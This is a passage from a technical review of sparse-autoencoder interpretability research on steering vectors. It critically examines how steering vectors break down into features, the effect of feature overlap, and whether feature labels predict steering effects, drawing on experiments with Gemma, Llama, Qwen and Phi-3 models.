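In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) decomposed *task vectors* into features. A prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" leads a model to continue with an opposite. The researchers averaged the activations at the arrows over many such prompts to get the task vector. Adding this vector at the arrow of a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task.

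The SAE's encoder also did badly on task vectors. In Gemma 1 2B, it listed more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction steered noticeably less well than the original vector. Gradient pursuit with 5 or 20 features didn't keep the effect either. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, the 2024 blog post that first described this work, gives one likely reason. In some cases, about the first 30 features that gradient pursuit picked were active on most tokens. A task vector is an average of activations, not a difference between them, so it keeps the components that all activations share, and gradient pursuit picks these first.

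Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore stopped trying to match the vector. Their method, *task vector cleaning*, starts with the encoder's coefficients θ and steers the model with the vector they produce, on 24 training examples without demonstrations. It then adjusts θ by gradient descent to minimise

L(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

where L is the model's loss on the correct answers, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients and λ sets how strongly the method favours short lists. It stops when the number of non-zero coefficients has settled.

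Across Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models, this method removed 50 to 80 per cent of the features while keeping the effect on the loss. Gradient pursuit almost always did worse. The remaining features often had labels that fitted the task. One was active on "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. When added one at a time, most of these features improved only one task, except among similar tasks such as translation.

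The cleaned vectors steer well, but their effects differ from those of the originals, so they are not the same vectors. They often had a lower loss, and in Phi-3 Mini they worked at earlier layers where the originals failed. On translating whole English sentences into Spanish, a cleaned vector made from single-word translations reached a loss of 14.68, compared with 18.13 for the original. The list θ describes the cleaned vector exactly, but it is evidence about the original only to the extent that the two are similar. The blog post rates the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low.

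Cleaning also depends on the initial coefficients. Random ones did not work, and according to the blog post, the search is confined to the features in the encoder's initial list. Cleaning therefore can't recover a feature that the encoder missed because its coefficient should be negative. Still, replacing the original vector is not a drawback for someone who wants a steering vector built from known features rather than an explanation of an existing one.

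### Subtracting two codes

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two activations in each contrastive pair separately instead, then subtracting the codes. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, which it works on, and the differences between the codes can be negative.

A short calculation gives the relation to the original vector. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the codes of the two activations in a pair, and e⁺ and e⁻ the parts that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then

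x⁺ − x⁻ = D(z⁺ − z⁻) + (e⁺ − e⁻)

because the decoder's constant vector b cancels. Averaging over all pairs gives

v = Dc + ē

where c is the average code difference and ē the average difference in errors. If the errors on the two sides are similar, ē is small and c is a nearly exact description of v. If they differ systematically, some of what distinguishes the two kinds of prompt is missing from the list. Mayne and colleagues mention the use of two SAE codes per pair, each with its own error, as a limitation.

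Infinitely many other coefficient vectors also produce Dc. The reason to prefer c is that it records which features were active when the steering vector v was made. That is a better reason to choose c than brevity, since c is usually long. However, the features that were active on the original prompts need not be the ones that change when the experimenter adds v to an activation on other text.

Conmy and Nanda had already tried the subtraction on OpenAI's older GPT-2 XL, using an SAE with 131,072 features. Their vector was the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They compared how often the steered text mentioned weddings with how much steering worsened the model's predictions. The difference between the two SAE outputs steered slightly better than the original vector at low and high strengths but notably worse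 at medium ones, so the omitted error term must have contributed to the effect at medium strengths.

Conmy and Nanda also tried selecting features by their labels, keeping only the interpretable ones from the positive prompt. The resulting vector did worse than the original at every trade-off between effect and damage. Adding three to five features from the negative prompt, with negative coefficients, greatly improved the result. They could not explain why those features mattered, but the improvement supports Mayne and colleagues' point that negative coefficients are part of how these vectors work.

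Labels were more useful for choosing which features to remove. The researchers had padded the shorter wedding prompt with spaces, and the vector contained two features for spaces. Removing those two directions from the original vector improved steering and got rid of stray double spaces in the output. For a vector that made the model angry, a single anger feature steered better than the whole vector, although it made up only 16 per cent of the summed feature activations on the token they examined. A feature's share of the summed activations is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes to steering.

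Later methods build the vector from code differences from the start. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) keeps features whose differences are consistent across prompt pairs. *SAE-SSV* (2025) takes the difference between average codes, restricts it to a small set of informative features and optimises the coefficients for the target behaviour and fluency. It adds the result, c, to the SAE's code and replaces the activation x with the decoded vector. The model therefore receives x + Dc − e, where e is the reconstruction error on the current token. The feature list accounts for Dc but not for the removal of e.

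### Deleting the features that differ least

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use code differences to clean up a vector. They rank features by the absolute difference between their average activations on positive and negative prompts, keep the top k, set the rest to zero, decode, and add the reconstruction error back. They then compute the steering vector from these edited activations. In the notation above, the result is

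v − Σ cⱼdⱼ, summed over the features j that were not kept

So the method subtracts the small entries of the code difference from the original vector and leaves ē in place.

They tested it at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B on six behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, with 50 open-ended questions each. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the desired behaviour. The table shows their results averaged over the six behaviours, for difference-of-means vectors and for vectors that are a linear classifier's weights.

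| Features kept | Difference in means | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| 5,000 | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 12.3% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the best k for each behaviour, which makes denoising look better in most cases. At a fixed k, denoising on average slightly helped the difference in means at three of the four settings and hurt the classifier vectors at all four. With 50 questions, a single answer changes the score by two percentage points, and choosing the best of four settings on the test questions favours denoising. The experiment does establish that removing many small coefficients need not destroy the effect of a difference in means.

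The steering vector still contains the error term, which no feature describes, so the result doesn't establish that the kept features explain the effect. The lists are also very long. Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, so with 5,000 or 10,000 kept features, the coefficients would not be unique even if everyone agreed on the list. In Gemma 2 2B, where Zhao and colleagues kept only 10 to 100 features, the success rate for coordinating with other AI systems rose from 14 per cent to 24 per cent with 50 features, but was 12 per cent with 100.

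### Training a dictionary on differences

Another way to bring steering vectors within an SAE's training distribution is to train it on them. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, pair each activation from a positive dataset with the most similar activation from a negative one and subtract, which gives thousands of difference vectors instead of one average. They train a small SAE on these differences without centring the data or including a constant term in the decoder, so that every reconstruction is a sum of features alone. The positive and negative data are unsafe and safe answers in one experiment, and answers to medical questions and to general instructions in another.

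A small dictionary could remove much of the ambiguity. Hiramatsu and colleagues use far fewer features than a general-purpose SAE because they expect a single dataset to contain few concepts. If the dictionary has no more features than the activation has dimensions, and its directions are linearly independent, the null space contains only zero, so every vector in the span has exactly one description, however many features that description uses. They do not claim that their directions are independent, but this is easy to check by computer. However, a small dictionary may not span the whole space, and it cannot describe anything outside its span.

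Their labels also come from steering. They steer the model with one direction at a time on general instructions, and a language model describes how the answers differ from unsteered ones. They then test the description on new instructions. Such a label describes an effect on the output, so it fits an intervention better than an ordinary SAE label does.

Hiramatsu and colleagues report that the resulting directions have distinguishable effects. This is partly a result of the selection, because a panel of language models discards directions that duplicate another's meaning. Editing the vector provides stronger evidence. The vector for unsafe answers contained components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The description had therefore identified parts of the vector that affected behaviour, which plausible labels alone could not have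 shown.

### What behaviour reveals about the vector

Most of these repairs rely on testing whether a vector built from the features still steers. This test can confirm a description of v only if no very different vector would steer equally well, but Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many would.

Their proposition applies when the added vector αv is small. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores, or logits, with respect to the activation x. Adding αv to x changes the logits by about αJ(x)v. If J(x)v₀ = 0 for some non-zero v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves this change the same. They conclude that infinitely many vectors in different directions cannot be distinguished from v by their effects.

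The proof has a gap. It defines two vectors as equivalent if they have the same effect on every prompt, but J(x) differs between prompts, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. The proof needs a single v₀ that works for every prompt. It also needs J(x) to have a rank below n. Since the vocabulary has many more tokens than the activation has dimensions, J(x) could have full rank, and then every direction would have some effect. The argument that the rank is low in practice relies on small singular values, which would make vectors only approximately equivalent.

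Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inert dimensions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, rather than by measuring the rank of J(x). This variation shows which directions the activations use, but not which ones the later layers respond to, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the connection between the two. Also, with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

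In the test with ten random unit vectors perpendicular to v, the average change in trait scores stayed below the threshold of 0.2 standard deviations for every trait and model. In a larger test with 50 directions, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and seven of the ten combinations of trait and model stayed below the threshold. The exceptions were sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama. In a comparison across types of prompt, however, truthfulness and agreeableness changed by about 0.7 on the original type, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers.

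All these perturbations had length 1, and we can't tell whether that is large or small without knowing the length of v. A separate test used perpendicular vectors with the same length as v and measured how far the logits moved.

| Trait | Qwen: steering | Qwen: adding the perpendicular vector | Llama: steering | Llama: adding the perpendicular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
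| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

In Qwen, the random vector moved the logits about as far as steering did. In Llama, it moved them between 54 and 84 per cent as far.

Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same data as support for their claim, because adding a perpendicular vector to v moved the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. In Qwen, the first movement was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second. But we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if the later layers respond equally to every direction. Adding the perpendicular vector moves the activation by the length of v, while replacing v with a random, nearly perpendicular vector moves it by √2 times that length, which gives a ratio of 1/√2.

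They also compared v with the direction in which the activations from the contrastive prompts vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 (for sentiment in Llama) to 0.32, yet the resulting trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The two Llama sentiment vectors may be functionally equivalent in the model, but their scores would also be similar if neither had much effect on sentiment. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring each vector's effect relative to unsteered text.

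Image generation provides a cleaner example. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compares its own steering vectors with those of SAEdit, a method based on an SAE. For two edits, adding a smile and changing the style to anime, the two methods' vectors had a cosine similarity close to zero. Both methods produce the edit, though their images may differ in other ways.

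These results make it plausible that many different vectors can give the same result on a coarse measure of behaviour, such as a trait score. They don't show that different vectors produce identical outputs, and the logit measurements are evidence against this for random directions. An earlier abstract of the same work, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, suggests that assumptions such as sparsity or consistency across layers could single out one vector, but the later paper lists several such constraints as untested.

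Whether behaviour identifies the steering vector v is a separate question from how many feature descriptions v has. Even if every vector had a unique effect, v could still have many descriptions in an overcomplete dictionary. With a dictionary that has no null space, each vector would have one description, but different vectors might still produce the same behaviour.

Both gaps remain when researchers use steering to check a decomposition. A rebuilt vector with the right effect may still differ from v, as Kharlapenko and colleagues' cleaned task vectors do, and even an exact copy of v doesn't settle which of its descriptions to choose. A stricter check would also steer with the remainder v − Dc alone. If the remainder also produces the behaviour, the list of features has missed part of the cause, even if the rebuilt vector steers well.

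## Experiments that vary how much features overlap

If overlap between features makes it hard to tell which ones caused a change in behaviour, changing a single feature should have cleaner effects in a dictionary whose features overlap less. Some researchers tested this by training such dictionaries, and others by comparing features with and without close neighbours in ordinary dictionaries. With less overlap, a model more often wrote the name the experimenter had inserted, but a smaller change was enough to make a model refuse requests when the feature being changed had close neighbours.

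### A bound on the spillover from one feature

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove a bound on the side effects of changing one feature. They assume that every feature has a true value zᵢ and that the activation is exactly z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ. The later layers estimate each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. Because the directions overlap, the estimate for feature i is

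zᵢ + Σ (dᵢᵀdⱼ)zⱼ, summed over j ≠ i

Ideally, a matrix A would turn the true values into logits, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The actual model applies the same A to estimates of those values.

Now raise feature j by δ. Ideally, only zⱼ changes, but in the model the estimate of every other feature i also moves by δdᵢᵀdⱼ. The squares of these unwanted changes add up to δ² times the sum of squared cosines between feature j and all other features. Averaged over all choices of j, this is δ²(m − 1)q, where q is the average squared cosine over all pairs of different features. The theorem is

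average mismatch ≤ ½‖A‖²(E₀ + δ²(m − 1)q)

The mismatch is the expected squared distance between the ideal and actual probabilities after the intervention. ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector, and E₀ is the expected squared error in the estimates before the intervention. The intervention's contribution to the bound therefore grows with the square of the push and in proportion to the average squared overlap.

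Reducing overlap lowers this bound only to a point. By the argument behind the Welch bound, (m − 1)q is at least m/n − 1, which is 27.4 for 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. Even in the best dictionary of this size, pushing one feature changes the estimates of the others by an average of 27.4δ² in total squared length, compared with δ² for the intended change.

The bound is also loose. The squared distance between two probability distributions never exceeds 2, so the bound is informative only if ‖A‖δ is below 0.38. The intended change to the logits then has a length of at most 0.38, which is usually too little to replace one name with another. The later layers of a real model are also not linear and may not respond to small readings. The theorem gives a reason to expect less spillover with less overlap, but it can't predict how much. In a simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions, Miller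 and colleagues found smaller mismatches when the average squared overlap was lower.

### A model adapted to a less overlapping dictionary

For the main experiment, Miller and colleagues started from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features. They trained it further on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems, and added a penalty of λ times the sum of squared cosines between features. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step.

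They then froze the decoder and inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, so the later layers received only its reconstruction. Finally, they fine-tuned the model's attention layers and the rest of the SAE to work with the frozen decoder. They repeated the procedure for λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, did not differ significantly among the four models.

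To test interventions, they found 12 features for male first names and chose 30 problems about a man or boy. In every problem, they swapped each name for each of the other 11, which gives 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 swaps. Wherever the original name's feature was active, they set it to zero and inserted the new name's feature with a value of 200. At this value, at most 1 per cent of the outputs still contained the old name. The new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of outputs with the strongest penalty and 62.2 per cent without one, and the rate rose with each increase in the penalty strength λ.

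Accuracy on the problems hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the swaps were isolated, since, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the answers don't depend on the person's name.

They also measured interference more directly. One measure is the share of the original answer's tokens that the new answer keeps in the same order. The other, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each feature was active in the two answers.

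| Penalty λ | Original answer preserved (higher is better) | Change in active features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Both measures were worse with the two weaker penalties than with no penalty, although the right name appeared more often. Only the strongest penalty improved both measures, and the improvement was slight. The success rate for names measures whether the intended change happens, but the theorem is about unintended changes. The evidence for the theorem's prediction is therefore weaker than the rise from 62.2 to 74.9 per cent suggests.

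Tests with other concepts gave mixed results. For animals, the strongest penalty preserved more of the original answer (0.819 compared with 0.761), but the change in active features was within the margin of error. For places, it reduced the change in active features from 0.236 to 0.182 but did not preserve more of the answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, with a smaller SAE, stronger penalties again made the right name appear more often. The two strongest also removed the old name more reliably.

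The strongest penalty also reduced the number of features the SAE used to about two thirds, which could explain part of the gain. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* gives some support to this explanation. In an SAE for Pythia 70M, a penalty on the size of the weights eliminated about 90 per cent of the features, and the share of steering attempts that succeeded rose from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent. The average absolute cosine between the surviving features was 0.042, almost the same as the 0.043 without the penalty, so the paper attributes the improvement to the smaller dictionary. That comparison has its own selection problem, because it left out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, which had no valid explanation. In both experiments, a comparison with an unpenalised dictionary of equal size would help to separate the effect of less overlap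 from the effect of fewer features.

Miller and colleagues' model also differs from the models researchers usually steer, because its later layers have adapted to the dictionary and receive only the SAE's reconstruction. Each test swaps one feature for another, so the results don't show how the model would respond to changes in dozens of features at once.

Replacing even one feature with another could have an effect that the new feature's label did not predict. Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that was active on words such as "aquarium" and whose automatic label was about aquarium capacity or fish populations. The model then wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem correctly.

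### Other penalties on overlap

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, had already trained dictionaries with less overlap, without changing the language model. At each training step, they divided the features into random groups and penalised the squared cosine similarity between each feature and its closest neighbour in the group. They compared these dictionaries with a standard BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and with a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested subsets of the dictionary so that the first features stay general.

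One of their tests switches features off to remove a misleading cue, such as gender when a classifier predicts someone's profession. The table shows the results at layer 20 of two models.

| Model | SAE | Average cosine with closest neighbour | Cue removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.385 |
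| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.327 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.107 | 0.151 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.149 | 0.191 |

Both alternatives did better than the standard SAE, but the one with the least overlap did not do best. Another test, which comes closest to measuring isolated interventions, changes one attribute of a city and checks that the others stay the same. All three performed equally well on it, despite a threefold reduction in overlap.

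The angle between two decoder directions may be the wrong target. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, argue that targeting it addresses feature absorption only indirectly, because absorption concerns when features are active. Their penalty therefore also depends on the activations of similar features across a batch of texts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead pushes the encoder direction of each general feature to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others. Adding one feature then barely changes the SAE's reading of another, even if their decoder directions overlap. Miller and colleagues' theorem doesn't make this distinction, since it uses the same directions for writing and reading.

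### Features with close neighbours need a smaller push

Overlap also varies naturally within a dictionary. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used this variation to predict how hard each feature must be pushed. From each SAE, they selected 75 to 300 features that affected the model's output and were active more often on safety-relevant requests than on neutral text. For each feature, they looked for the smallest steering coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-relevant requests by 10 percentage points. They compared this coefficient with the feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour and its average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours.

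A negative rank correlation means that more crowded features needed smaller coefficients. The table leaves out features that never reached the threshold.

| Model and layer | SAE features | Correlation with average of 50 neighbours | Correlation with closest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | −0.288 | −0.299 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | −0.435 | −0.404 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | −0.512 | −0.425 |
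| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 16,384 | −0.125 | −0.150 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | −0.546 | −0.490 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | −0.327 | −0.409 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | −0.188 | −0.266 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | −0.220 | −0.163 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 32,768 | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, the correlations were not statistically significant, and strong pushes often produced degenerate text. In Qwen, the features that never reached the threshold tended to be the more crowded ones, the opposite of the pattern elsewhere.

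Overlap predicts the order of the coefficients much better than their size. A regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation in new data, partly because the experiment tried only eight positive coefficients. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with the smaller SAE, 87 of the 88 responsive features needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5.

The refusal counts are also incomplete, since the keyword classifier detected only 57.5 per cent of refusals. Khan and colleagues infer that the true correlations are probably stronger. Their inference holds if the missed refusals are unrelated to crowding, but not if crowded features mainly produce the stock phrases that the classifier detects.

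Khan and colleagues explain the correlation by *co-recruitment*. Adding αdᵢ to an activation also raises its projection onto a neighbour by αr, where r is the cosine between the two directions. In Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, the average cosine with the 50 nearest neighbours was 0.21, so the neighbours' projections rise by about 10.6α in total, compared with α for the feature itself. If the neighbours also promote refusal, steering reaches the threshold at a smaller α. As evidence, they report that the neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with a general refusal direction, versus 0.038 for features that were hard to steer.

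However, they computed the refusal direction by averaging the selected features' directions. A feature surrounded by other selected features is likely to point towards that average, so it could steer well even without its neighbours.

Co-recruitment can't be literally correct for ordinary steering either, because the SAE is not part of the model. A finer dictionary gives a direction more neighbours without changing how the model responds to that direction. Khan and colleagues' data fit this objection. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were much closer in the wider SAE than in the narrower one (average cosine 0.547 versus 0.392), but the average coefficient needed was 3.39 in both. Crowding is more plausibly a sign that a direction lies in a region the later layers respond to. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the SAE is part of the model, so changing its geometry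 can change the model's behaviour.

On either explanation, the result makes it harder to attribute an increase in refusals to the feature that the experimenter raised, because many other features in the dictionary partly share its direction. In Gemma 2 9B, 59 of the 75 selected features were not active on 99 prompts from the pool used to select them, but steering along nearly all of the 75 directions raised refusals. What these features represent in ordinary text therefore does little to explain why the steering worked. Khan and colleagues left off-target effects to future work, so it is also unknown whether steering with crowded features changes behavior other than refusal.

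The apparent conflict with the name swaps may arise because the two experiments define success differently. A model can refuse in many ways, and steering that promotes several of them at once still counts as a success. A name swap succeeds only if the model writes one particular name, so steering that also promotes similar names can make it fail. If this explanation is right, overlap could help with broad behaviours and hinder precise changes, but neither experiment tested it.

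### Adding a feature's neighbours on purpose

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, use overlap to choose and weight the features they steer with. Common methods rank features by how much they differ between positive and negative examples and steer with the top k. Liu and colleagues keep only some of the highest-ranked features as a core and fill the rest of the k places with the core's nearest neighbours from a larger pool. They multiply each neighbour's coefficient by its cosine similarity to the closest core feature.

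They applied this to four ranking methods and three tasks: making text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and resolving conflicts between a prompt and the model's knowledge. The largest gain was in detoxification with Llama 2 7B, where one method's success rate rose from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent. Most gains in Gemma 2 2B were below 2 points, and the same method's detoxification rate barely rose, from 73.77 to 73.79 per cent. Fluency hardly changed.

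Another detoxification test in Gemma 2 2B compared adding neighbours to the core with adding other features. With the same ranking method throughout, the success rate was 70.2 per cent with neighbours, 68.6 per cent with the original top k, 67.0 per cent with random features from the pool added, 66.2 per cent with ten times as many features, and 65.6 per cent with the core alone. Similarity therefore seems to matter, not just the number of features. But adding similar features also makes the steering vector longer, so some of the gain may come from steering more strongly along directions the core already covers.

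The labels of the added features often don't explain why they would help. One core feature for detoxification was labelled as medical test results, and its closest neighbour, with a cosine of 0.44, was labelled as punctuation marks. A core feature for frustration or anger had a much more relevant neighbour, labelled as profanity and strong negative emotions, but their cosine was only 0.20. An explanation that listed the labels would include the punctuation feature, although that feature may mostly add to the vector what it shares with its neighbours.

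### When many features change together

Miller and colleagues' theorem covers a change to one feature, but its assumptions also give a prediction for dense interventions. If an experimenter adds coefficients c₁, …, cₘ, the estimate of feature i changes by

cᵢ + Σ cⱼ(dᵢᵀdⱼ), summed over j ≠ i

and the squared length of the push is

‖Dc‖² = Σ cᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼ(dᵢᵀdⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

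The cross terms cᵢcⱼ(dᵢᵀdⱼ) can add up or cancel. A pair of features lengthens the push if their cosine is positive and both are increased or both decreased, or if their cosine is negative and one is increased while the other is decreased. In the other two cases, the pair shortens the push.

Here are three interventions on 20 features, each with coefficients of size 1 and cosines of size 0.1.

| Cosines | Coefficients | Extra change in each feature's estimate | Squared length of the push |
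|---|---|---|---|
| All +0.1 | All +1 | +1.9 | 58 |
| All +0.1 | Ten +1, ten −1 | −0.1 for raised features, +0.1 for lowered ones | 18 |
| +0.1 or −0.1 at random | All +1 | Typically 0.4 in either direction | 20 on average |

The average squared cosine is 0.01 in every row, so it can't distinguish them. In the first row, the experimenter raised each feature by 1, yet each appears to rise by 2.9. The push is strong, but most of the change in each estimate comes from the other 19 features.

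The cross terms also determine the total interference across the whole dictionary. If the average squared overlap is as low as possible, then DDᵀ is m/n times the identity matrix. The squared differences between the intended and the estimated changes then add up to

‖c‖² + (m/n − 2)‖Dc‖²

For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, this total is about 1,554 in the first row and 496 in the second. Adding up the theorem's terms for 20 separate interventions gives 549 in both cases, which is too low by a factor of almost three in the first and slightly too high in the second.

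An orthogonality penalty on average overlap doesn't prevent the first case. Twenty features form only 190 of the dictionary's 2.1 billion pairs, so a group of related features can overlap considerably without noticeably changing the average. Even when mutual coherence, the largest overlap, is low, many small overlaps with the same sign can add up. An experimenter can check for this before steering by comparing ‖Dc‖² with ‖c‖².

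Training on ordinary text can produce overlaps that help reconstruction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of the words that occur in Wikipedia passages. It arranged the months in a circle and placed seasonal words near the months with which they occur, so interference from "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel, so raising all the months together would not have the effect on "Christmas" that raising "December" alone has. This was a toy network, but its interference term has the same form as the sum above.

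The extended theorem's ideal output also depends on c, the recipe the experimenter has in mind, but the model receives only Dc. In the triangle, "raise features 1 and 2 by one" and "lower feature 3 by one" describe the same vector, which changes the linear readout's three estimates by ½, ½ and −1. The squared differences from the intended changes add up to 1.5 for the first recipe and 0.5 for the second, so "lower feature 3" is the better description by this measure.

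## Experiments that test whether single effects predict joint effects

Knowing that an intervention raised features 1 to 20 lets us predict what a model will write only if each feature's label indicates what steering with it does and the separate effects add up. Many labels don't indicate this even when researchers steer with one feature at a time.

### Labels and the effects of single features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens it promotes. To find the promoted tokens, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the feature's decoder direction, and listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For its output score, they ran the model on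 the neutral prompt "In my experience," raised the feature by ten times the largest feature activation, and measured how much more probable the list's best-ranked token became.

They scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this pattern was reversed, and features in the layers between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

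A feature at layer 8 that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering strongly along its direction made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consisted of forms of the word "hair", and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. The label "primary" correctly describes a word the model has just read, but steering changes what the model writes next.

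Arad and colleagues report that steering improved two- to threefold when they kept only features with high output scores. Their baseline for that comparison was the scores published earlier for the same benchmark, 0.191 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.140 at layer 31. In their own replication, unfiltered features scored 0.293 and 0.387, and the best filter raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, so filtering improved steering by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The output score is also a short steering test, so the filter's success doesn't show that a feature's effect can be predicted from its label.

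In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole dictionaries by training 90 SAEs for three models and scoring each SAE for interpretability and steering. The interpretability score rates how well feature descriptions predict when the features are active. The steering score combines ratings of whether steered answers express the intended concept, follow the instruction and remain fluent. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and it disappeared among those with more than 500.

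They then selected the features that changed the model's next-token probabilities most. An SAE's interpretability had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how much this selection improved its steering. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective features. However, they measure improvement as a percentage of the SAE's original steering score, so SAEs that already steered well had less room for a large gain. This could hide a remaining benefit of interpretability.

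Labels and effects do agree in some systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited a driving model's camera images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian. Among the features that responded most to these edits, those that became more active also tended to increase braking when raised directly. This may be because a driving model that detects a red light should brake, whereas a language model that has just read "primary" should rarely write it again.

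### Describing a vector by what it changes

Another approach is to describe a steering vector by its measured effects. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, do this in three steps:

1. Generate many short texts with the steering vector v and many without it.
2. Feed all the texts back through the model and record the SAE's feature activations.
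3. Average the activations over each set and subtract, which gives one number per feature.

They applied this to each of the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years and mainly raised features for numbers. Steering with a feature for the word "say" raised a feature for "hello". These effects make sense as continuations, but the labels alone would not have been enough to predict them.

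The resulting list of effects depends only on v, so the dictionary's null space does not make it ambiguous. But the list describes the text the model writes at one steering strength, not the change to its activations. It can also be hard to interpret. For the month feature, the largest effect by far was on a common feature with no clear pattern.

Chalnev and colleagues then measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear function to predict them:

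ŷ = vM + b

Here ŷ is the list of predicted effects, M is a matrix with one column per feature, and b is a constant. In *SAE-Targeted Steering*, the experimenter chooses a feature j to promote and steers with

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

rescaled to length 1. The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature j, and the second counteracts side effects common to most steering vectors.

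They tested the method on nine topics, such as weddings and London. For each topic, they multiplied a topic score by a fluency score and took the best result over all steering strengths. These results averaged 0.360 for targeted vectors, 0.217 for contrastive vectors and 0.129 for the decoder directions of features about the topic. For London, the targeted vector scored 0.538 and the decoder direction 0.006. So the SAE decoder direction for a topic can be a poor choice for making the model write about it.

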